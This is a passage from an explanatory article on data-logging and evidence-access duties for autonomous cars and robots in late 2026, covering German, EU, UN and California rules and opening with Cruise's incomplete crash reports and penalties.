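Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging as well. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. The authorities needed a right to the complete record. Signing every entry in the car's log would not have prevented the omissions, because nobody had altered the log.

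### Access and logging duties in late 2026

The legal duties to record data in force in December 2026 cover only part of what an investigator needs, and they are stricter for cars than for other robots. Germany's Road Traffic Act, which contains the rule on unavoidable harm, requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned evasive manoeuvres. The data include position, speed, weather, outside commands and the software version. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand them, and so can an injured person who needs them for a claim. But the required data don't include the options the car's software evaluated or why it selected one of them.

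The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a record of events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without a driver's attention, requires that the software version be identifiable for each recorded event.

California's vehicle code requires an autonomous car to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep that data for three years. The code sets no minimum for the time after a collision, so a recorder that stored only the required data could have missed the dragging in San Francisco entirely. A 2021 federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and its 2025 version gave them five days to report the most serious ones.

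Fewer such duties apply to a care robot sold in the European Union today. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and will let authorities see the source code if other ways of checking a system are not enough. These rules were originally due to apply to AI safety components in machinery and medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a one-year delay. The Act mostly leaves cars to separate rules on vehicle approval.

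From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to keep the versions of safety software installed on a machine traceable for five years after each installation. Machines with software-based safety systems must also record data about safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year. This comes closer to an ethical black box than the rules for cars do, but it covers only safety. If the care robot broke a patient's confidence without putting anyone in danger, the regulation would not require a record of why.

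A new EU directive on product liability will also make it easier for people harmed by a robot to get evidence. It covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to adopt it. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer can prove otherwise. A company could therefore lose a case by withholding its robot's log, but the directive doesn't require robots to keep one.
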